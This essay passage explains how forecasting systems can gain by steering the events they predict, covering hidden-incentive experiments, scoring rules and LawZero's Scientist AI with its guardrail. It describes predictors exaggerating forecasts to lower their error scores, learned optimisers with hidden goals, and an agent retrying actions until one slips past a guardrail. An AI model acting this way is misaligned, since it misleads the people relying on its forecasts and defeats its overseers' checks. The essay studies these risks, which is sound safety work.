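The expected score, where lower is better, reaches its maximum of 0.25 at the fixed point and is 0.20 for forecasts of 0 and 1. Both extreme forecasts are false, since they claim certainty but are wrong one time in five, yet they score better than the honest forecast because they change the event. The honest forecast leaves the shortage as uncertain as a coin toss. An extreme forecast makes it fairly predictable, which lowers the expected score by more than the exaggeration raises it.

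The size of the effect depends on how strongly people react. If the chance were 0.3 + 0.4p, the fixed point would still be 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25. Forecasts of 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.30, so the honest forecast would be best. Even when reactions are weaker, a smaller exaggeration can reduce the error if the fixed point is closer to certainty. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. If that chance is 0.6 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 0.75, with an expected error of 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 lowers the error to 0.1833.

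As these examples show, "an accurate forecaster" can mean one that matches its forecasts to the world or one that pursues a low error score by any available means. For the fuel shortage, the first would publish 0.5, while the second, if it knew how drivers react, would publish 0 or 1.

### Which training arrangements reward steering

Suppose the network currently forecasts 0.4, so that the chance of a shortage is 0.44. The slope of the expected error has two parts:

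2(p − q) + 0.6(1 − 2p)

The term 2(p − q) treats the chance of a shortage as fixed. It equals −0.08, which favours raising the forecast towards 0.44. The term 0.6(1 − 2p) accounts for the forecast's effect on that chance. It equals +0.12, which favours lowering the forecast, since a less likely shortage is easier to predict. A training method that uses only the first term moves the forecast up towards the fixed point, while one that uses both moves it down towards 0.

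Training a network once on a fixed record doesn't reward it for raising or lowering the chance of an event, because its forecasts can't change the recorded outcomes. If the record comes from years when nobody published fuel forecasts, and shortages followed 20% of warnings, the network learns to forecast 0.2. Publishing that forecast raises the chance of a shortage to 0.32, so the forecast is now too low.

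Engineers usually respond to such errors by retraining on the new outcomes. The network then learns to forecast 0.32, which raises the chance of the event to 0.392. Each further round multiplies the gap between the forecast and the fixed point of 0.5 by 0.6, so the forecasts approach 0.5. The expected error of the published forecasts rises from 0.232 to 0.244 and eventually to 0.25. Retraining makes the score worse in this example because each round fits the latest outcomes as if the network's forecasts had not affected them.

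Hardt analyses a general version of this process and shows that engineers can measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. Here the forecast rises by 0.12 and then by 0.072. The ratio, 0.6, is the strength of the drivers' reaction, and engineers can use it to calculate the fixed point without further rounds. If the influence is stronger, retraining may never settle. On a video platform that promotes the videos it expects people to watch longest, each extra minute of predicted viewing might add more than a minute of real viewing, and the predictions would keep growing. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this, although the predictions then generally settle below the viewing times they produce.

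Drifting to a fixed point can still do harm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers' reactions create three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining that starts below 60% settles at 10%, while retraining that starts above 60% settles at 90%, making a run likely. The outcome depends on the starting point, not on any preference for predictable banks. If the newspaper instead chose the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, it would forecast a run with certainty, and the actual chance of a run would be about 95%.

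That kind of choice can happen without anybody intending it. Suppose engineers release versions of the fuel network in separate towns, keep whichever has the lowest error and make slightly altered copies of it. Versions that publish 0.4 or 0.6 have an expected error of 0.248, which is lower than that of a version that publishes 0.5, and more extreme versions have lower errors still. After enough rounds, the remaining versions publish 0 or 1. None of them needs to represent drivers, tanks or panic, because the engineers select versions only by their error.

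The engineers could avoid this by publishing one forecast and testing the other versions privately against the same outcomes. If the published forecast is 0.5, a private version that says 0.4 has an expected error of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the published one. Drivers never see the private forecast, so exaggerating it doesn't reduce its error.

A program can learn from live results through either kind of process. It may treat each outcome as the correct answer and adjust the forecast towards it, which uses only the accuracy term. Or it may vary the published forecast at random and reinforce the variations that scored well, which also uses the steering term.

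| Arrangement | Effect on the fuel forecast | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training once on a record from before publication | Learns the old frequency of shortages | 0.2 |
| Retraining on outcomes that the forecasts have shaped | Moves from 0.4 to 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Nudging the forecast towards each live outcome | Rises slowly from 0.4 | Close to 0.5 |
| Reinforcing variations that score well when published | Falls from 0.4 | 0 |
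| Keeping the version with the best published record | Favours versions further from 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

Reinforcement learning does not by itself create pressure to steer the events being forecast. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) describes a rainfall network tuned by reinforcement learning and rewarded for placing rain correctly to within about 25 kilometres and for predicting heavy and light rain about as often as they occur. When engineers compute such rewards from past rainfall, the network can increase its reward only by changing its forecasts, because the rain has already fallen. A supervised network may be under more pressure to steer events if its makers keep the version with the best live results.

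Whether a network comes to steer towards accuracy therefore depends on the feedback loop as well as on the network. Of two copies of the same network with the same loss formula, one could publish 0.5 and the other 1 because their makers used the live results differently. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls training "consequence-invariant" when no training signal depends on the effects of deployed predictions.

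### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a model trained in the ordinary way would learn that changing its own data is rewarded. They call an incentive present when some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the model would not learn that behaviour even with plenty of capacity and practice.

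In one supervised test, a program repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next turn and becomes easy to predict. A program fails the test if it accepts a larger error now to make the problem easier later. Programs trained by plain gradient descent almost never failed.

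The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. The loss function was the same, and only the rule for choosing which learners to keep had changed.

In a second test, a reinforcement-learning agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the agent half a point immediately but gained it a whole point on the next turn. The researchers set the training to count only immediate reward, so the agent should never have cooperated. Plain learners passed this test too, and population-based training again produced many failures. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari player, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time even though no population was involved. An agent that cooperates on one turn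 has usually cooperated on the previous turn as well, so cooperation coincided with high rewards that the earlier move had earned.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment after every turn, so that each learner's investment benefited the next learner in that copy. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain training, except in some small populations with very frequent selection.

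It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where readers became more interested in whatever topic the program showed them and came back more often if they liked it. Some drift in readers' interests was inevitable, but population-based training made it faster and larger while also improving accuracy. When programs of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training increased drift only among those that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Among weaker programs, those trained this way caused less drift than the others. A poor predictor may therefore be unable to exploit an incentive that selection has exposed.

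The researchers built the opportunity to steer into all three environments, so we can't infer from the experiments how often it arises in commercial recommenders. The experiments do show that a harmless-looking change to training can teach a predictor to steer. A team that tests a plain version of its network and later adds automatic selection on live performance can't rely on the earlier test.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways a predictor could come to steer events, even if its forecasts never affected the outcomes it was trained on. A network might learn to search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Or a network trained only on historical data might learn something like "make the score high", which fits all of that data, and apply it in new ways once it can influence events. This is the CoinRun problem again. Training on a fixed record removes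 the reward for steering, but it doesn't prove that the network has no tendency to steer. There is little reason to expect either in GraphCast, because its inputs contain no information about who will read the forecast or what they will do.

### Scoring rules for forecasts that matter

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. But this is guaranteed only when forecasters cannot influence the event, a condition that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper.

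Oesterheld and colleagues found that no strictly proper scoring rule restores the guarantee. For every such rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even though exactly one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

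For events with two possible outcomes, a proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. Such a rule must give accuracy vastly more weight at some probabilities than at others, so a network trained on it might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near a half. No proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point in this way when there are three or more outcomes.

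In simulations of 948 random situations with five outcomes each, the average distance between the forecast that scored best under squared error and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, so substantial dishonesty was common. The simulations assume a forecaster that knows exactly how people will react and maximises its score. They measure the incentive to misreport, which may never affect a network trained on old records.

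Even a rule that rewarded only fixed points, meaning forecasts that stay accurate after people react to them, would leave a choice when there are several. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model that forecasts share prices and takes into account that people will trade on its forecasts. It could predict a fall and be right because the forecast caused people to sell. If people reject forecasts that look bad, the model has an incentive to find predictable futures that only seem good to them.

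Hudson's remedy starts with a separate forecast for each action a decision-maker might take. This alone is not enough, because a false forecast can still earn a better score than an honest one. Suppose action A has a 50% chance of success and action B only 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56.

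Hudson therefore has two forecasters compete and rewards each with its own score minus its rival's. Pushing the decision-maker towards a predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster's reward changes. Hudson proves that honest forecasts of the best action are then an equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can make them one without favouring particular outcomes in advance.

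In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately let the training signal pass through the decision. Models trained in the ordinary way became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and their users stopped benefiting from further training. Zero-sum training prevented this. Hudson then removed the part of the signal that passed through the decision from the training of models that had already learned to manipulate. Manipulation declined, and it declined faster and further when two differing forecasts from the same model competed. A tendency to steer outcomes can therefore partly persist after its cause is removed, and engineers who find one should expect to have to train it away as well.

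### Weather systems that choose their own measurements

A weather network can't improve its score by making the weather calmer, but it could by choosing what to observe. People already aim measurements at difficult storms. Before a blizzard in February 2026, the balloon company WindBorne coordinated with the US weather agency NOAA to take measurements in and around a disturbance over the northern Rockies that helped drive the storm. NOAA fed the results into its physics-based model in real time.

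Work on handing this choice to a network is at an early stage. In *Assimilation of Long Duration Stratospheric Balloon Drift and Soundings in AI Weather*, Tian and Tindle (2026) describe their work on feeding balloon data to AI models as a step towards "observation-adaptive" prediction. One obstacle is that a system has to identify which measurement would most improve its forecast. EISWG, a group that advises NOAA, warns that AI models' estimates of how a forecast depends on its inputs are often too noisy to be of much practical use.

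Some of the parts exist separately. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller that learns to keep a balloon near a target, using wind forecasts as one of its inputs. Suppose engineers joined such a controller to a weather network and rewarded the whole system for the accuracy of its later forecasts. It would learn to send balloons to places because measurements there improved those forecasts, which is instrumental behaviour. Butlin's instrumental view would count the system as an agent, and attributing to it a desire for accuracy would help us predict where the balloons went next.

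This system would pursue different things depending on how its makers checked its forecasts. If they compared the forecasts with an independent record of the whole globe, it would score better by sending balloons to measure the air above a developing storm. If they compared them only with the balloons' own readings, it could score better by sending the balloons somewhere calm, where tomorrow's weather is easy to predict. WeatherNext 3's early biases in places with few weather stations came from a similar gap in coverage, but the network did not control where the stations were.

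Measurements from chosen sites could also enter the training data. ECMWF has asked whether data from field campaigns, in which researchers study particular weather at close range, could help train networks that learn directly from observations. As long as researchers choose the sites, these data only give the network a different record to learn from. If the network chose the sites, its makers would need to test it against measurements it did not help select.

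## Scientist AI and the proposal to build predictors without goals

Some AI researchers have proposed building systems much more capable than weather models that would only answer questions. These systems would not act on the world to make their predictions more accurate, as a weather system that steered its own balloons would. If a very intelligent machine could be as free of goals as GraphCast appears to be, people could use its knowledge without having to give it the right goals.

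### Oracles, tools and agents

An early version of the proposal was oracle AI, a highly intelligent system confined to answering questions. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier work on oracles assumed that a superintelligence already existed and looked for ways to contain it. Such confinement is fragile because a system with its own goals could still pursue them through its answers.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a powerful AI need not have such goals. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, and a weather network is also a tool by this definition. An agent, in contrast, would carry out the plan itself.

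The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will tend to replace tools. A system that acts on its own conclusions is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person to approve each step. Acting also helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend more time on. The balloon system would have this advantage over GraphCast.

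Much of the industry has since moved in the direction Branwen expected. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, says the leading AI companies increasingly focus on agents that can plan and act across almost any task. LawZero is developing an alternative called Scientist AI, whose central component would make predictions without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call it the most holistic framework they know of for making AI safe by design.

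### Why text is harder to predict safely than weather

GraphCast learned from weather records, but language models learn to predict text by people who write to persuade, instruct, sell or deceive. To predict the next line of a negotiation, a language model has to infer what each side wants.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares a language model to a network that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become text in the training data. A good predictor of the footage has to model things outside the frame, because they may soon affect what is in it. Users can take advantage of this, for example by supplying text in which a researcher begins a project and asking for the results a year later. The model then has to predict the work done in between.

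This ability is also dangerous. If a malicious AI is the most likely author of a text, a good predictor will continue the text as that AI would, and the user may not notice. For example, a request for a scientific paper far beyond human ability could make an AI the most likely author.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay about AI that accepts correction and shutdown, distinguishes goals in the predicted text from goals in the model. A model that predicts a chess champion's moves produces moves that tend to win, but it need not value winning. The essay acknowledges that the text can still be harmful, since dangerous instructions have the same effect when followed whether or not the model has goals. But it argues that a predictor is less likely to produce them by accident than a system that searches widely for high reward, because the predictor would have to be given a badly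 chosen prompt and lack safeguards. The search can arrive at something dangerous without any such mistake by its user.

In 2023, *Conditioning Predictive Models* argued that careful prompting of predictors was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, partly because prediction is a simple objective that training might instil more reliably than others. The plan also assumed that the model would be myopic, making each prediction as good as possible and never worsening one to make later ones easier. Basic language-model training, unlike FastNet's rollout training, encourages myopia because the training program supplies the recorded word after each prediction, whatever the model predicted.

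Developers have moved further from pure prediction since then. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the most powerful systems first learn to imitate human text and then receive rewards for answers that users approve of. This second stage can make the model a worse predictor. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that fine-tuning made the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers less reliable on a test of general knowledge.

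Dung and Mai describe further evidence that imitation can go wrong. When researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, the models began to misbehave in many unrelated areas. Later research linked this to internal representations of "evil" characters that the models had learned from their original training text. GraphCast could not fail this way because its training data contain no characters to imitate.

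### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues want to use the knowledge in human writing without training a system to imitate the writers. Their central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for which word is likely to come next.

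Before training, a separate process would label all the data. Direct measurements, the results of running computer programs and proven theorems would count as facts. Everything else would be labelled as something somebody said, with the source and date. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* illustrates the difference with "Newton has an apple" and "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". Even the record of a lie is then accurate data, because the liar did say it.

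The Predictor would then have to explain why people said what they did. When someone makes a claim, the training process must consider its truth as one possible explanation. The aim is to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given an initial estimate, called the prior, and all the evidence.

For example, suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2. A careful reporter would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. After reading the reporter's article, the posterior is

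(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

If the source is an advertiser who would make the claim whether or not it was true, the advertisement is no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 0.2. A hundred copies would also leave it at 0.2, although they would make a model that imitates text more likely to repeat the claim.

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn about facts, and not just about what people say, because one fact can explain many records. For example, a compound being poisonous can explain a laboratory measurement, a warning label and a doctor's report. They treat this as an assumption for experiments to test. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer would generate intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate the probability of each. People could then inspect the reasoning behind an answer.

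The remaining requirement, consequence-invariant training, is that no part of training may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause when people use them. This applies to the choice between saved versions as well as to the loss, so engineers could not keep whichever fuel-shortage network had the best record in live use. Data on later events could be used only in a new training run.

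The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating the release of an answer as an event. The training program would block any error signal from passing back through the released answer. If several answers would each come true once published, the surrounding software would choose between them by rules that people can check.

Bengio and colleagues use an example to show why accuracy is not enough. A counter moves up or down by one at each step, and if a predictor publishes a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 for an upward move, that becomes the real probability. The predictor could publish 0.75 whenever the counter is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above 5. These forecasts would all be correct, yet together they would push the counter towards 5.

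In this example, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat up and down as mirror images. If it publishes 0.75 when the counter is at −3, it must publish 0.25 when the counter is at 3. The predictor that steers towards 5 breaks this rule because it publishes 0.75 in both cases, but a predictor that steers towards 0 would satisfy it, since 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every network along the way, because a half-trained network will almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

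### A limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

Even if training never rewards steering, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. Scientist AI would therefore have a guardrail that uses the Predictor to check its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail would estimate how much doing so would raise the chance of a harm the designers had specified, compared with giving no answer.

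In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail software withholds the figure. The guardrail fails if the Predictor underestimates the chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit.

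They prove that, at any point in training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, they imagine a huge number of networks with random starting weights and sort them into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

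For example, suppose that at most one network in a million is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this fraction by no more than 100. The trained Predictor's chance of being dangerous is then at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000, whichever band it ends up in. If training could multiply the fraction by a million, the limit would be 1 and the theorem would not constrain the risk.

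The proof is simple, so the argument depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues think R_shell is small because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. They imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns of conversation each. For all of that harm to occur, the Predictor would have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of networks made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

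Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. A single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, if one network in a thousand in some band failed to recognise gradual manipulation, R_shell would be at least 0.001, however many conversations the harm required. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous networks could be much more common than they expect if the loss barely penalises the errors that matter for safety.

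The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. If no training signal depends on the effects of a network's answers, training can favour dangerous networks only if danger happens to correlate with something else that training favours. Researchers could look for such correlations by checking whether the gradients used in training help to identify dangerous networks among those with similar loss.

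The claim that R_shell is small is easier to refute than to establish. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would show that the fraction is large, but failing to find any could mean that the researchers had not searched well enough. Generating random networks would not help with the low-loss bands, which matter most, because almost none of the networks would predict well enough to fall into them.

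Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor should eventually be safe too. The result gives no assurance about a Predictor with limited training.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem concerns harm from misalignment within the Predictor. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse by people, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so if the data contain too little information about some hazard, the Predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still miss that hazard.

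Other problems remain for later work, including questions designed to trick the system and interactions between several Predictors. Designers must also specify the harm to guard against, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question. LawZero's announcement therefore describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

Nobody has yet shown that a complete system meets the requirements. Bengio and colleagues state what the labelling process must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The immediate aim, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save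 the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

### Hidden goals, hidden knowledge and commercial pressure

One worry is that the Predictor could contain a learned optimiser with a goal that training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or cause the network to underestimate harm repeatedly. They require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, so repeated underestimates should raise the network's loss.

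This addresses the risk of a network that often gives false answers better than the risk of one that gives them only in a few unusual situations, because rare errors would add little to the average loss. It also doesn't help with harms that a single moderate error could cause, which Bengio and colleagues exclude. A learned optimiser could be the common cause of thousands of coordinated errors, so the chatbot calculation gives little reassurance about it.

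Another worry is that the Predictor might internally represent information that its output leaves out. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a network that predicts the view from a camera pointed at a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the network should predict the same view as if the diamond were still there. Its internal activity might represent the theft, but its output would not show it. GraphCast may be a harmless example, since some of its features track the extent of sea ice although it never forecasts ice.

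Scientist AI is meant to reduce this problem by letting people ask directly whether the diamond is in the vault and inspect the reasons for the answer. A false explanation should conflict with other statements whose probabilities the Predictor has estimated, and training penalises such conflicts. Bengio and colleagues say this solves only part of the problem, because a network may have internal representations that it can't put into words.

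Dung and Mai's main concern is that companies would have little commercial reason to use Scientist AI. They assess proposals partly by their "safety tax", meaning what people must give up to make a system safe. Building nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, for instance, would avoid many dangers, but developers would have to give up so much that few would agree to it. When Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI safe against seven ways those methods could fail, Scientist AI was one of the two most promising in theory. But they expect systems trained this way to be much less capable than conventional ones for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use them. They also suspect that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, whatever its designers intend.

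Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle retain everything a language model needs to predict text, while ordinary software around it ran searches and used other tools. LawZero adds that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because honesty supports both. Even if this is right, it does not address Branwen's point that customers will pay for systems that finish tasks by themselves.

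Offering Scientist AI as a guardrail is a more practical reply, because companies could add it to their agents instead of replacing them. But the safety theorem would then cover only one part of a larger system. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop Scientist AI itself, because they face less competitive pressure.

### What makes a weather network safe

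LawZero's researchers say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions available to a system. For Scientist AI, they want to limit the last two while increasing intelligence as far as possible. GraphCast, a weather network, has little of any of the three, so we can't tell from its safety record which matters most. Forecasters' daily use of such networks therefore doesn't show that goalless predictors are safe.

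If GraphCast had a goal, such as making the weather easier to forecast, it could still output only numbers describing the atmosphere, with no information about who would read them. The most harm it could do directly would be to produce a bad forecast, which it can already do by mistake. Human forecasters could check its output against other models and the observations that arrive a few hours later.

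A Predictor with no goals could still have expert knowledge of chemistry, computer security and human psychology, and a user could ask it which recipe for a toxin was most likely to work. Scientist AI therefore needs a guardrail even if it turns out exactly as its designers hope. A weather network doesn't need one, because it predicts only the weather.

These comparisons suggest that a weather network is safe mostly because it knows and can do little, and because people check its forecasts before acting on them. Its lack of goals matters less, since it could do little to pursue a goal anyway. Goals become more important as a system gains knowledge and control, because they would determine how it used both. Years of safe weather forecasting are therefore weak evidence that a general predictor would be safe.

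### Harm without goals

Weather networks can still do serious harm without intending to mislead anyone. If officials relied on a forecast like the ones that wrongly showed Hurricane Lee weakening, they might not evacuate people in the storm's path.

The danger grows if forecasters stop checking networks against other methods, and using several networks may help less than it seems. Suppose each of three networks misses one extreme storm in ten. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same storm only once in a thousand. But if they learned from the same records and failed on the same kinds of storm, all three could miss the same one in ten. Dung and Mai make this point about AI safety methods, and it applies equally to forecasts. Weather networks often share training records and faults, such as blurred storms. Physics-based models are a useful check partly because they are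 likely to make different mistakes.

A planner with a goal can also use a predictor that has none, as the flight-planning software used the contrail network. Someone who wanted to cause harm could do the same. A planning program could use the same accurate model of how smoke spreads to look for the release point that would expose the fewest people or the one that would expose the most.

Even a well-meant planner can turn a predictor's rare mistakes into frequent ones. Suppose a predictor checks 1,000 dangerous plans and wrongly rates one of them as safe. If someone picks one of these plans at random, there is a 99.9% chance that it will be stopped. But a planner that searches all 1,000 for the lowest predicted risk will choose the plan that was wrongly rated safe. It will do so even if it has no way to detect the mistake, because the mistake gives that plan the lowest predicted risk.

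LawZero's proposed guardrail would face the same difficulty. If it blocked an AI agent's action, the agent could try others until one passed, and an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn which kinds of action tend to get through. Even if the guardrail's errors were very rare and served no goal, the agent would still find them. The guardrail's average accuracy would therefore be a poor measure of how well it controls an agent, and its makers would need to test it against agents that have many attempts and a reason to get past it.
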